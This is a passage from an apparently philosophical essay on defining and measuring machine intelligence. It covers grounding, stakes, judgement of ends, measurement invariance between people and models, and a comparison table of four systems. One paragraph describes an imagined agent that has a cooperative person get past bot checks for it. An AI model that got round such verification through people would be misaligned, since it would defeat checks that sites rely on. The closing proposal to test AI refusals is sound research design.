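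Hendrycks and colleagues warn that developers can use a model's strength in one area to hide a weakness in another. For example, a model that can't form lasting memories can reread a long record of its past work each time it starts a task. Whether this counts as cheating depends on whether the definition treats the record as part of the system, just as using notes in an exam is cheating only if the rules forbid it.

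*Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, by Marcus Ma and Shrikanth Narayanan, describes an imagined agent that must earn money online with help from a cooperative person. The person transfers payments and gets past bot checks, but only on the agent's instructions, so the ideas must come from the agent. This rule about outside help is clear, but the example also assumes that computing costs almost nothing. An agent that earned $1,000 while using $5,000 of computing would succeed under this assumption but lose $4,000 without it.

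Ma and Narayanan define intelligence by four properties: motivation, prediction, an understanding of causes, and learning from experience. By "motivation" they mean whatever directs an agent towards states that rank higher for its goal. They say an "uncaring" program that only follows instructions could be intelligent, and they regard the ability to create new goals as part of human intelligence only. But they think every property except prediction requires grounding, a consistent causal connection between symbols and things outside them. Their definition therefore requires a form of content, but it doesn't require an agent to have a stake in what happens or to judge its ends.

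Joseph Chen proposes that intelligence combines the ability to predict the future accurately with the ability to benefit from those predictions. "Benefit" could mean reaching a goal or being better off. A chess engine that predicts its opponent's reply and wins a bishop benefits in the first sense, but it benefits in the second only if things can go well or badly for it. Anyone who applies this definition to a machine must say which sense they mean, because only the first makes intelligence purely a matter of effectiveness.

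A definition must settle whether intelligence includes judging which ends to pursue. The *Nature* commentary compares language models to the oracle at Delphi, which could be intelligent even if it only answered when asked a question. Will Conner, another contributor to the Daily Nous discussion, thought it plausible that general intelligence requires forming new goals in new situations. Current agents can already set themselves subgoals, such as writing a missing test before they repair a program. If Conner's requirement also includes deciding whether the program is worth repairing, it needs an argument that general problem solving depends on such decisions.

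### Measuring the same thing in people and machines

Even when a definition says what to observe, the same observation may mean different things in a person and a machine. Psychologists have a similar problem when they compare groups of people. A test has measurement invariance if equally able members of two groups have the same chance of getting any given score:

P(score | ability, group 1) = P(score | ability, group 2)

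Suppose an arithmetic test asks how many balls a cricketer bowls in seven overs. English and American pupils who are equally good at arithmetic may score differently on this question, because more of the English pupils know that an over has six balls. For the Americans, the question partly tests what they know about cricket.

Invariance can also fail between generations. Joseph Chen cites estimates that average IQ scores have risen by 5 to 25 points per generation, but many researchers think intelligence itself has risen less. In 2004, Jelte Wicherts and colleagues compared earlier and later test-takers in five sets of data and found that the tests were not invariant. Higher scores therefore didn't simply reflect increases in the abilities the tests are supposed to measure.

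The differences between people and machines are much larger. In many intelligence tests, people repeat a list of digits backwards. Those who manage longer lists tend to reason better, probably because both tasks involve holding information in mind and rearranging it. A one-line program can reverse a million digits but can't reason.

Equal scores can therefore hide unequal abilities. Ignoring chance errors, suppose that scores on a reasoning test follow the equation

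score = a + b × ability

Suppose a test score equals a + b × ability. For people, a is 10 and b is 5, so someone with an ability of 6 scores 40. A language model has seen many of the questions in training, which raises a to 38 and lowers b to 1. The model also scores 40, but its ability is only 2.

Tom Sühr, Florian Dorner and colleagues gave personality questionnaires to language models and found that the models often agreed both that they were introverted and that they were extraverted. People who agree with one of these statements usually reject the other, so a model's extraversion score can't mean the same thing as a person's.

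*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) observes that AI researchers have debated general intelligence largely without using psychologists' work on it. David Ilić and Gignac did use it in 2024, when they compared 591 language models on 12 tests. Models that did well on one test tended to do well on the others, and the same is true of people. But this doesn't establish that the tests measure the same ability in models and people. Larger models trained on more text may improve at everything at once, for reasons that have little to do with why some people do better than others. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues point out that factor analysis, the statistical method behind such findings, can't rule out other causes of the same pattern.

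Someone who only wants results can often do without invariance. If the sample of patients is fair, a hospital can compare a doctor and a program at diagnosis by counting how many patients each diagnoses correctly. Invariance matters when people treat a score as a sign of a wider ability. For example, most people who win an olympiad medal could learn to run a laboratory, but a medal is weaker evidence that a model could.

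### Four systems and four definitions

The effectiveness column applies a definition that requires success on many kinds of task through planning, reasoning and problem solving. The other columns show whether each system meets a further requirement. If a definition also requires a stake, for example, a system must pass both the effectiveness and stake columns to count as intelligent.

| System | Effectiveness | Content | Stake | Judgement of ends |
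|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | No, it has one fixed response | Yes on teleosemantics, no on Searle's view | No | No |
| Chess engine | Only at chess | Yes on teleosemantics, no on Searle's view | No | No |
| Block's stored table | No, but yes if only results count | The programmers' sentences have content, but the table's own states track only the conversation | No | No, the judgement is the programmers' |
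| Current AI agent | Yes on many tasks, less so in open-ended research | Yes for some states on teleosemantics, no on Searle's view | **No verdict:** no agreed test | **No verdict:** no agreed test |

Whether a machine's internal states mean anything depends on which theory of meaning is right. If teleosemantics is right, researchers can look inside the system for evidence of meaning. On Searle's view, no improvement in a program's answers could show that it understands them.

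A definition could settle whether the AI agent has a stake by adopting a particular theory of wellbeing. Current agents would have no stake on an enactive theory, but some might have one if stable preferences were enough. If having a stake requires feeling, the answer depends on whether the agent is conscious, and researchers disagree about how to find out. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) uses a statistical model to combine evidence about consciousness. On a reading of the evidence that favours language models, the probability that they are conscious was 0.793. It fell to 0.099 when the assessor changed only how much each level of description matters, such as a system's behaviour or its physical structure. The paper treats human beings and thermostats as clear cases and places current AI between them.

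Judgement of ends is hard to test for a different reason. An agent that refuses to help someone make poison may be judging the goal or repeating a refusal that its developers trained. Knowing that training produced the refusal doesn't settle which, since people's judgements also depend a lot on their upbringing.

A better test would be to change the facts and see whether the agent's objections change with them. Researchers could tell an agent to cut a hospital's costs by closing a clinic. In one version, there is another clinic across the road, and in a second, the nearest is 100 miles away. A third changes only the colour of the building. An agent that objected only when patients would lose their care would at least be responding to a relevant fact. But, like Häggström's atheist, it might be predicting other people's objections without sharing them. The researchers could then check whether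 the agent still acted on its objection when obeying would earn it a higher reward. Even if it did, its training might only have given it a stronger preference for protecting patients, and there is no agreement on what further evidence would show that it had judged the goal for itself.
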